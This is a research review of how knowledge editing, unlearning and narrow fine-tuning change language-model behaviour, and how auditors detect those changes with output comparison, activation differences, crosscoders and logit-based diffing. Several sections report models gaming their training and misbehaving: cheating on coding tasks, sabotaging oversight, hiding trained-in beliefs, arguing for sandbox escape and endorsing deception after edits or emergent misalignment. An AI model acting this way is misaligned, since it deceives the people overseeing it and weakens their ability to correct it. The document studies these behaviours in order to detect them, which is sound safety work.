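Belieni and colleagues' results for ALKN contradict the earlier ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, its utility fell from 0.534 after one request to 0.004 after five. Wuerkaixi and colleagues had measured a utility of 0.453 after five requests in Phi-1.5, and Xu and colleagues found that ALKN retained 0.62 of the reference score after 300 requests.

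The models and request sizes differ, but the way Belieni and colleagues chose ALKN's settings may also have contributed to its poor results. They picked the run with the highest harmonic mean of utility and forget quality. Forget quality is a p-value, so it can be extremely small. A healthy model with a utility of 0.45 and a forget quality of 0.0001 has a harmonic mean of 0.0002, while a ruined model with a utility of 0.004 and a forget quality of 0.1 has one of 0.008, so the rule would select the ruined model. This can't be the whole explanation, because they used a different rule for RWKU, a set of questions about real people, and ALKN also did badly there. Its utility on RWKU was 0.156 after five requests, compared with 0.497 for the original model.

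Results for O³ also conflict. This method leaves the original weights alone and learns removals in a separate LoRA module, and a detector controls when the module is applied. Belieni and colleagues found that O³ preserved utility on TOFU but forgot little, while on RWKU it forgot more but lost most of its utility. In Xu and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.64 for forgetting and 0.63 for retention after 300 requests. An engineer can't assume from any of these papers that a remedy will work on a different model and stream of requests.

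### What the scores leave out

All four groups measured whether the model forgot the removed material and how much of the rest it kept. The table shows what their main results cover after the last request in a series.

| Study | Longest series | Scores after the last request | Calibration | Refusals | Truthfulness | Open-ended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Khanna | 4 | Forgetting, retained knowledge | No | No | No | No |
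| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | 7 | Forgetting, utility | No | No | No | No |
| Belieni and colleagues | 5 | Forgetting, utility | No | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | 300 | Forgetting, retention, MMLU, commonsense questions, arithmetic | No | No | No | No |

The "truth ratio" in the TOFU utility score compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to fixed questions. It doesn't test whether a model repeats common falsehoods or misleads people in conversation.

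These four papers therefore measure accumulated loss of utility but largely do not measure behavior after many removals. Stable utility would be weak evidence that behavior is unchanged, since a single removal aimed at one category of refusals also weakened refusals in other categories, while the MMLU score barely moved.

Tang and Khanna ran TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, on Llama 3.2 3B after a single TOFU removal. The model scored 0.439 after removal with SimNPO alone and 0.449 with SimNPO plus the full contrastive term, a difference well within the error. They did not list the original model's score, so the comparison can't show whether removal itself made the model less truthful.

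They also asked the altered models all 400 questions about the removed authors and found no refusal phrases in the answers. With the full contrastive term, the model often repeated itself instead. The most common four-token sequence made up an average of 47% of the four-token sequences in an answer, compared with 6% for SimNPO alone. The weak term gave far more coherent answers. If the same holds for the news articles, the setting that held up over four requests also makes the model repeat itself when asked about removed material.

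A model's utility score can fall because it has started refusing questions it could answer. Belieni and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to say "I don't know" and found that it had almost no utility left after five rounds, which they describe as collapse. But when they supplied the preceding words of a removed answer, the model still predicted 49% of the tokens correctly, compared with 30% for the model damaged by gradient ascent. It may still have been able to answer many ordinary questions but learned to decline them all. Counting its refusals on the retained questions would have shown whether this was the case.

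## Persona and honesty: comparing free-form answers after ten edits

The tests described so far look for changes that a researcher thought of in advance, such as lost refusals or lower confidence. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding changes that nobody specified. One language model compares answers from the original and edited models and proposes a difference, and another checks the proposal against new answers. After only ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, the method found dozens of differences that a standard persona test had missed. Some seem to concern ethics, though the evidence for those is weaker.

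### How the search works

The prompts come from three collections. Persona comes in 135 groups of 1,000 statements, each group about one trait or opinion, and the prompt asks the model whether it would say the statement. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. BOLD has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, on subjects such as actors and religions, for the model to finish. The researchers sorted the TruthfulQA questions into 15 groups by topic and the BOLD openings into 50.

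Each group then goes through four steps:

1. Both models answer the same prompts in up to 112 tokens of free text.
2. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes how their content differs, in about 100 words.
3. A second language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as the judge. It reads the description and one new answer, without knowing which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the unedited model.
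4. After 200 such ratings, half of them for each model's answers, a statistical test checks whether the unedited model's answers tend to get higher ratings.

The new answers come from prompts that GPT-5 has not seen, because any two sets of 20 answers differ in some way, and a description of that difference could fit only those 40 answers.

The number of tests creates another problem. If the two models were identical, about 7 of 135 descriptions would still pass at the usual 5% level by luck. The researchers correct for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first i of them, where i is the largest rank for which

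$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions to about 5%. Pope and colleagues call the accepted descriptions validated. Computing cost about 10 cents per description, or $20 for all 200 descriptions of the edited model.

### What an AUC of 0.63 means

The strength of each description is its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (not the risk-coverage curve). This is the chance that a random answer from the unedited model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the edited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The validated descriptions of the edited model on persona prompts averaged 0.63, so given one answer from each model, the judge would tell them apart correctly about 63 times in 100.

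An AUC of this size could come from a minority of striking answers. Suppose a share s of the edited model's answers are unmistakable and the rest look just like the original's. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = s \times 1 + (1-s) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{s}{2}$$

and an AUC of 0.63 means that about 26% of the answers give the model away. Nearly all the answers could also differ slightly, and the AUC can't distinguish these two cases.

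For a useless description, the standard error of the AUC is about 1/√(3N), or 0.041 with N = 200 ratings. When 41 of 135 descriptions pass, the weakest of them must have a p-value below about 0.015, which means an AUC above about 0.59. The average AUC of 0.63 includes only descriptions that passed, so it overstates how different the models were on a typical group of prompts.

### A trial with 36 planted personas

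To check the method, Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this for 36 personas, each time using prompts about the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed, with an AUC of 0.94. Another language model judged that about 65% of the descriptions named the planted persona, including at least one in every run. Two human raters agreed with that model on 77% and 83% of a sample of 60 descriptions, and with each other on 77%.

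The method identified the persona with a desire to influence the world in 88% of the prompt groups but the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights in only 10%, probably because Gemini tended to avoid expressing that opposition.

The trial shows that the method can identify a large change without a prior description of it. It provides little evidence about small changes, because an explicit instruction alters answers far more than the edits did. A harder trial would add a persona to only a quarter of the answers, which would lower the AUC to the level found after editing.

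### Ten edits to Llama 3

The researchers applied ten edits from zsRE in sequence. One set the theater director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, Albania, and another set Mohammad Naseem's to Tajikistan. The rest changed dates, parents and universities. Edit success rose from 36% to 98%. Locality was 80%, so the standard scores already gave some sign of damage.

The usual persona test compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the reply. Across the 135 traits, this score moved by an average of only about 0.015. The comparison of free-form answers gave a very different result. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs, with the mean AUC of those that passed in brackets. (The paper's running text swaps the labels of BOLD and TruthfulQA.)

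| Prompts | Proposed | Ten ROME edits | Harry Potter removal | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 135 | 41.0 (0.63) | 0 | 108 (0.74) |
| BOLD | 50 | 37.3 (0.71) | 10.0 (0.59) | 25.3 (0.70) |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 (0.71) | 0.7 (0.58) | 12.7 (0.71) |

The last column compares Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek trained on many reasoning examples. Ten edits are supposed to change only ten facts, but on BOLD they produced more validated differences than that training did. Part of the reason is that the judge rated 200 answers per description for the edits and 120 for the reasoning model, and weak differences are easier to validate with more answers.

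Pope and colleagues group the differences into three themes. The edited model's answers drifted toward the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. The model tended to turn prompts into assessments, with rating scales, answer keys or diagnostic labels. It more often endorsed maximizing utility and gaining dominance, or justified harm and deception.

ROME's formula may explain the first theme. Each edit shifts the layer's output along a single line for every subject, though by varying amounts. For the Seyler edit, that line leads toward outputs that make "Tirana" likely, so a large enough shift could make the model mention Albania in answers about unrelated people. Pope and colleagues also connect the drift to the edited facts but did not test a mechanism. Belarus appears in none of the ten edits, though it was once part of the Soviet Union, like Tajikistan.

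They suggest that the assessment-like manner comes from the question format of the edits. The prompts may also be a source, since "Is the following statement something you would say?" reads like a questionnaire item. In the comparison with the reasoning model, the original Llama was the one that produced quizzes and labels, so editing may have strengthened an existing tendency.

### How strong is the evidence for ethical drift?

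These are some of the validated descriptions, with their AUCs on new answers from the same group of prompts and from other groups:

| Prompts about | How the edited model's answers differed | Same group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainers | Recast them as exiles, prisoners or other political figures | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Neuroticism | Gave diagnoses and named scales instead of personal stories | 0.73 | 0.61 |
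| Having maximum impact on the world | More often endorsed spending every resource on ambitious goals | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Escaping a sandbox (a restricted test environment) | Treated it as imprisonment and more often argued for escape | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Being dishonest for a good cause | More readily treated deception as a useful tool | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The topic drift is hard to dispute, but the ethical examples have AUCs close to the lowest that could pass. The descriptions about sandboxes and dishonesty did little or no better than guessing on answers from other groups, so they are poor evidence of a general change in character.

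A description can also pass the test even if part of it is false. As Pope and colleagues acknowledge, the test shows only that the description as a whole helps the judge recognize the edited model. In the run they summarize in detail, 14 descriptions support the ethical themes, and five of them also appear as evidence for the assessment-like format. For those five, the judge could have recognized the edited model by its rating scales alone. Testing each claim in a description separately would settle this.

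Some of the apparent ethical drift may be incoherence. According to the same summary, the edited model repeated itself, contradicted itself and wrote non sequiturs far more often than the original. An incoherent answer to a statement about lying can endorse the statement by accident. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* used random noise in the weights as a control. The same control would help separate ethical drift from incoherence here, provided that the noise made the text about equally incoherent.

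Pope and colleagues report neither perplexity nor a general exam score for the edited model, so it is unclear whether either measure would have revealed the damage. In tests by Li and colleagues, ten ROME edits lowered Llama 2's MMLU score only from 45.9% to 45.7%, so an exam score might well not have shown it.

The edited model was also a base model, which has had no training to follow instructions or keep a consistent character. It continues whatever text it receives and may speak as one kind of person in one answer and another in the next. The edits changed the mix of voices, which is different from weakening values that a developer had trained in. The nearest evidence for a chat model comes from Hazra and colleagues, who found a rise in unethical answers after a single edit, mostly on the topic of that edit.

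The number of validated differences also depends on the judge. About 88 of the 200 descriptions passed with Qwen, 50 with GPT-5 nano, and 42 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A weaker judge can overlook real differences, so the lower counts don't mean the higher one is wrong, but counts from different judges should not be compared. Even with Qwen, the count for persona prompts had a standard deviation of 12 across three runs.

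### Removing Harry Potter

Pope and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 2 7B from which Eldan and Russinovich had removed knowledge of Harry Potter by fine-tuning. None of the 135 persona descriptions passed, although the judge rated 400 answers for each, twice as many as for the edited model. GPT-5 had proposed a difference for every group, so this result is reassuring about false alarms.

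On BOLD, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed. The altered model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing words, or gave vague or incorrect information about people and religions. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. An auditor who used only persona prompts would have reported no side effects.

This second finding is less certain than the first. The differences were slight, with no AUC above 0.644, and only one or two of the 200 descriptions passed with the other two judges. The contrast with the ten edits also doesn't show that removal is gentler than editing, because the two cases used different models and different methods of changing them.

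### Other ways to compare outputs

Comparing two versions of a model to find what changed is called model diffing. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that use only the models' written answers. In the first, a language model lists the differences between paired answers, and software groups the recurring ones. In the second, a separate model reads both sets of answers, and a network called a sparse autoencoder breaks that model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognizable pattern. The method then picks out the features whose activity differs most between the two sets.

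Kempf and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts and scored the resulting descriptions on another 500. They recorded how often the described behavior appeared (frequency) and, when it did, how often it appeared in the predicted model (accuracy). Comparison by a language model and a feature-based method did about equally well on both scores in three comparisons. The language model gave broader descriptions. For an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported greater use of tables, while the feature-based method reported more of the pipe and hyphen characters that tables contain. Comparison by a language model is therefore a reasonable first choice for an auditor, with features as a supplement for small formatting details.

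Keeping frequency and accuracy separate matters for rare behavior. One tested model had learned to give risky financial advice. The description of its harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, which gives an AUC of 0.517 by the formula above. Pope and colleagues' test would need roughly 7,000 ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even without correcting for multiple tests. A behavior that appears in one answer out of 30 could be the most important change in a model, and a test with 200 ratings would almost certainly miss it.

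Both methods failed to detect that a version of Gemma 2 9B from an earlier study had learned in training to assume that its user was a woman. They did detect that its answers had become shorter and poorer, which were real side effects of the training. Few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and even those rarely did. Kempf and colleagues warn that these methods have not been tested enough to serve as a safety audit on their own.

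*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models without generating answers. It gives both models the same existing text and records the probability that each assigns to every word. It combines the two probabilities with a vector that represents the word in its context, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the result to find groups of words that one model predicts better. A language model labels the groups. One such group is "were" in phrases such as "if you were".

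BehaviorBox found such differences even between models with nearly the same perplexity, including Llama 2 7B (9.86 per word) and OLMo 2 7B (9.80). Tjuatja and Neubig did not apply it to edited models. The method could show which kinds of text an edited model has become worse at predicting, but a model's predictions for someone else's text are only indirect evidence of what it would write.

### Tests of honesty after fact edits

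There is very little direct evidence on honesty after fact edits, and most of it consists of TruthfulQA scores. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports them after 50 and 100 sequential edits to medical facts, together with scores on GSM8K's arithmetic problems:

| Model and method | TruthfulQA after 0, 50 and 100 edits | GSM8K after 0, 50 and 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 54.1, 55.1, 54.9 | 77.9, 76.7, 76.5 |
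| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 54.1, 47.6, 47.9 | 77.9, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Llama 3B, AlphaEdit | 49.7, 49.9, 49.9 | 64.6, 65.4, 62.2 |
| Llama 3B, MEMIT | 49.7, 51.5, 48.2 | 64.6, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 64.7, 63.6, 63.2 | 81.9, 82.1, 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 64.7, 63.4, 56.5 | 81.9, 65.9, 1.1 |

Truthfulness scores hardly changed with AlphaEdit, but the MEMIT results suggest that this may mean little. After 50 MEMIT edits, the smaller Llama scored higher on TruthfulQA than before, though it could no longer solve any arithmetic problems. The edited Llama models were producing unreadable text, such as random punctuation. The test presumably compared the probabilities of prewritten answers, so a model that can't write a sentence still scores near 50. In Li and colleagues' tests, ToxiGen scores also rose as the models broke down.

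A coherent model can do well on TruthfulQA and still mislead people about other things or contradict itself when questioned. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) describes edited models that gave the new answer, then denied it when the conversation turned to related facts. In 22% of the samples, the model took back the new answer without settling on either that or the old one. One model claimed that the actress Ellie Kemper was a fictional character. Conflicting knowledge is a simpler explanation for this behavior than dishonesty.

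The best evidence that a false fact can affect honesty more broadly comes from fine-tuning. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B with LoRA on question-and-answer pairs that asserted one false fact about a news event, and repeated this for 12 facts. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, scored how true each statement appeared to the model. The researchers defined the surviving belief in the true fact as

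$$b = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

All the models asserted the false fact when asked. Those with a higher b also gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. A fact about Pluto was an exception, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues left it out of at least some of the correlations. They found no clear loss of general knowledge.

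The way the researchers produced the training answers also affected misalignment. In one version, they told the model writing the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. In the other, they gave it a description of a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of data.

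In a related experiment, researchers trained the model on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Internal measures of dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism (cunning in the pursuit of power or advantage) rose the most, and they rose further as the answers became more wrong. When the training data contained wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with mild errors to more than 60% with the worst errors.

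If the same relationship holds for ROME or AlphaEdit, shallow edits could be a risk to honesty. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that edited models often produced a new answer but did not judge the matching statement to be true, and Slocum and colleagues found that facts inserted with AlphaEdit did not survive questioning. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only LoRA fine-tuning, which repeatedly trains the model to write whole false answers. Their result is also unlikely to explain the ethical drift that Pope and colleagues describe, because most of those ten edits concerned obscure people, about whom Llama 3 probably had no strong belief to contradict.

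*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about misalignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the length of the training responses explained most of the effect. When response lengths were equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues kept their true and false data similar in length and form, so this artifact is less likely in their case.

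No published experiment appears to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence, before and after fact edits. The closest result comes from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which reduced sycophancy in open models by deleting a tiny set of weights that supported it. The models kept most of their other abilities but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. A test that counted only how often the models gave in to a user would have missed this loss. Testing an edited model for sycophancy therefore requires both well-supported and baseless corrections, scored separately.

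## Finding changed behavior from activations and output probabilities

A behavior that appears in one answer out of 30 is hard to catch by reading answers. Researchers can instead run the original model and the changed model on the same text, then compare their internal activity or the probabilities they assign to the next token. These numbers can shift even when the written answers look alike. Researchers have tested three such methods on models trained on invented documents to answer as if false claims about baking were true. One such claim is that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F.

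### Activation differences on unrelated text

At each layer, a model represents each token as a vector, called an activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the result for each of the first five token positions:

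$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n}\big(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\big)$$

The text doesn't have to mention cakes. If training shifted the model toward baking on every input, that shift remains in the average, while differences that vary from text to text mostly cancel out.

The researchers turned the vector into language in two ways. With Patchscope, they inserted it into a prompt that repeats each word immediately, so that the model outputs the word the vector best matches. For a baking model built on Gemma 3 1B, the top words included "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". With steering, they added a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about a cake-baking method.

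They then gave these results to GPT-5, which could also send prompts to both models, and had it work out what the training had been about. A separate model graded GPT-5's conclusion from 1 to 5. For models trained on false facts, a grade of 2 required identifying the right topic, and higher grades required specific facts. The table covers 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of them trained on false facts.

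| What GPT-5 received | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

GPT-5 did far better when it had the activation differences and sent no prompts than when it sent 50 prompts without the differences. It usually found the topic but missed the details, so an auditor could use the method to decide which questions to ask but would still have to ask them.

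### Why the traces may be unusually strong

Minder, Dumas and colleagues warn that these results probably overstate what the method can do on ordinary models. They attribute the results to overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so a constant push toward that subject improved the model's predictions on all of them.

To test this, they took the part of each activation that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's value. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models, while predictions of ordinary text got better in two. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the activations had moved so far from the original's that replacing almost any part of them did some harm.

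Mixing ordinary web text into the training data clearly weakened the traces, even at one ordinary document for every ten training documents. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Slocum and colleagues used the same one-to-one mixture to produce false beliefs that mostly survived questioning, so a firmly held false belief may leave few traces for this method to detect. Broad training for chat also left few or no traces.

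### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

An average difference gives one vector per position, which can blend several changes together. A crosscoder tries to separate them. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into features, by learning a single set of features for both models. Let a be the original model's activation on some token and b the fine-tuned model's. The crosscoder computes

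$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\tfrac12(E_{\text{base}}\,a + E_{\text{ft}}\,b)\big), \qquad \hat a = D_{\text{base}}\,z, \qquad \hat b = D_{\text{ft}}\,z$$

where TopK keeps only the largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the four matrices to make the reconstruction error small:

$$L_{\text{recon}} = \|a-\hat a\|^2 + \|b-\hat b\|^2$$

Each feature i has one output vector per model, and comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature more:

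$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 means the fine-tuned model is almost the only one that uses it. In the baking model, a feature for the false oven temperature should score near 1.

Ordinary crosscoders often fail to learn such a feature. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) traces the problem to the joint loss, which favors features that help reconstruct both models' activations. Suppose the baking feature is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 2% of the fine-tuned model's squared activation on those tokens. A shared feature that is active on one token in ten and accounts for 2% in both models reduces the loss 200 times as much. Because only a limited number of features can be active at a time, the crosscoder learns the shared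 feature instead.

### How Delta-Crosscoder changes the loss

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards predicting the difference between the models:

$$L_\Delta = \big\|(b-a) - (D_{\text{ft}}-D_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

The method reserves 20% of the features for what the two models share. It sets those features to zero in z_Δ, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. It also makes the differences larger by collecting answers to 200,000 random prompts, with each model writing half of the answers, and running both models on every answer.

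The paper tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models. A method succeeded on a model if steering with one of its top three features changed the trained behavior and the texts that most activated that feature matched the behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder that reserved shared features but lacked the new loss succeeded on six, and ordinary crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts for one version).

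In the baking model, the main feature was most active on text containing words such as "cake", "butter" and "450". The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend 450°F, but it agreed with the claim when the researchers added this feature to its activations.

Two details weaken the results. By default, the crosscoder was trained partly on the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, though Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. They also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every R value outside the shared group stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because identical models have no differences to misread, and comparing a model with a copy that has harmless random noise added to its weights would be harder.

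Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as activation differences at revealing false facts and misalignment, but worse on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Its advantage is that it produces a fixed set of features to inspect, without repeated queries from an investigating model. However, training it takes about 200 million tokens of text, which would be a burden for an auditor comparing many checkpoints.

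### Diff Mining: the tokens that gained most

Diff Mining needs only the models' scores for the next token, called logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the original model's logit for each token v from the fine-tuned model's, after the same context x:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

One method is to list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then count how often each token appears in these lists. The suggested settings cover 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. A model trained on false baking facts may assign "cake" a slightly higher logit at thousands of positions without ever writing the word.

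The method detects such small changes because it ranks tokens by relative gain. At a given position, logit differences equal differences in log probability plus a constant, so a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 ranks above one that rises from 20% to 40%. Reading sampled answers would almost never reveal the first increase.

A single list can mix several subjects. Kocher and colleagues separated them with non-negative matrix factorization, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. They applied it to a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words. A third was almost entirely capitalized word fragments from the headings in the invented documents. An auditor could mistake such leftover formatting for an important change.

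Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than activation differences at every tested ratio of ordinary text to training text, from zero to two to one. It also helped an investigating model more. It is therefore the better choice when training was less narrow, but the two methods come from overlapping groups of researchers, and nobody else appears to have repeated the comparison.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched a belief about that programming language. Some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are looser, and the people matching tokens to beliefs already knew the list. An auditor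 without the list would still have to work out which belief a token like "chocolate" relates to.

The choice of text also matters. Running the method on Spanish or multilingual text surfaced color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish that English text had not revealed. Because the method lists gains, an auditor looking for something lost in a removal should also run it with the two models swapped.

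### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Changes in a model's character are harder to find than changes in topic because no obvious vocabulary marks them. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behavior in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter.

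In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal change. They found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and recorded which features became more active after fine-tuning made the model misaligned. It then steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, to see which ones caused misaligned answers. The most effective, named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations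 produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

The rise in this feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This perfect separation is less surprising because the researchers had used many of the same misaligned models to select the feature.

The toxic persona feature also responded to smaller proportions of bad training data than the usual test did. When 5% of the data was bad, the feature was clearly more active, but the test found no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. These were separate models trained on different mixtures, so the result doesn't show that the model trained on 5% bad data would have gone on to misbehave.

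Another model provides better evidence that the feature can give an early warning. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, the model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests found increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew what the bad behavior was, a model could grade it reliably, and the training was short and narrow. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to bring out misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, where an auditor would have had to recognize them.

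### Persona features in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, which removed changes caused by the subject itself. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules had become more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had become less active.

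Steering with a single feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But how much a feature had changed did not predict how strongly it affected behavior. In each comparison, most of the 200 features with the largest increases were unrelated to alignment, and only a fifth of the roughly 30 that the researchers selected in each model could cause misalignment. An auditor who examined only the few largest changes could therefore miss the important one.

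Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same material did. The form of the training data evidently matters as well as its subject, which is one reason to doubt that fact edits work the same way. A ROME edit is meant to produce a short answer such as "Tirana", which conveys little about the character of whoever gives it.

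### Persona-model collapse

A model can also lose some of its ability to keep characters distinct, rather than adopt a worse character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer questionnaires as 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every question ten times in each role. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose either end of the scale.

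| Questionnaire | Original | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |

Answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as the inverse of the average spread between repeated answers. Across four models, consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Most of the instability was therefore an ordinary effect of fine-tuning. Without the secure-code models for comparison, an auditor would have mistaken it for misalignment.

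None of the four models showed a statistically detectable loss on MMLU. The test used only 228 questions, and two models scored about 2.3 points lower, so a small loss remains possible. GPT-4o answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple lookup task with the same answer format, which rules out a general failure to follow the instructions.

To look for the same change inside a model, Costa and Vicente recorded the activations that 1,000 role descriptions produced in Qwen3-235B. They measured how many directions the differences between roles occupied:

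$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i. The value is 4 if four directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and 1 if only one direction has any variance. At the last layer, the insecure-code model's value was 10.5% below the original's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only about half a percentage point. The internal evidence is therefore much weaker than the questionnaire results, and it comes from only one insecure-code and one secure-code training run.

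### A small part of the weights

A tiny change in a model's weights can change its persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in activations between the two runs gave a small set of "persona" directions that existed before any harmful training.

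Blocking those directions in the activations during harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But blocking those directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the method did not isolate the side effect.

Nadaf then tried to remove the persona after training by editing the weights. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, so a comparison of weights could easily overlook it, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf also cleared the persona directions from certain weights, but the model became misaligned again at the same dose of steering as before. A model can therefore retain a disposition after an edit meant to remove it.

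### What exists for edited models

No published study appears to have applied activation differences, crosscoders or Diff Mining to models edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Several studies examine the internals of edited models, but to detect the edit itself rather than side effects.

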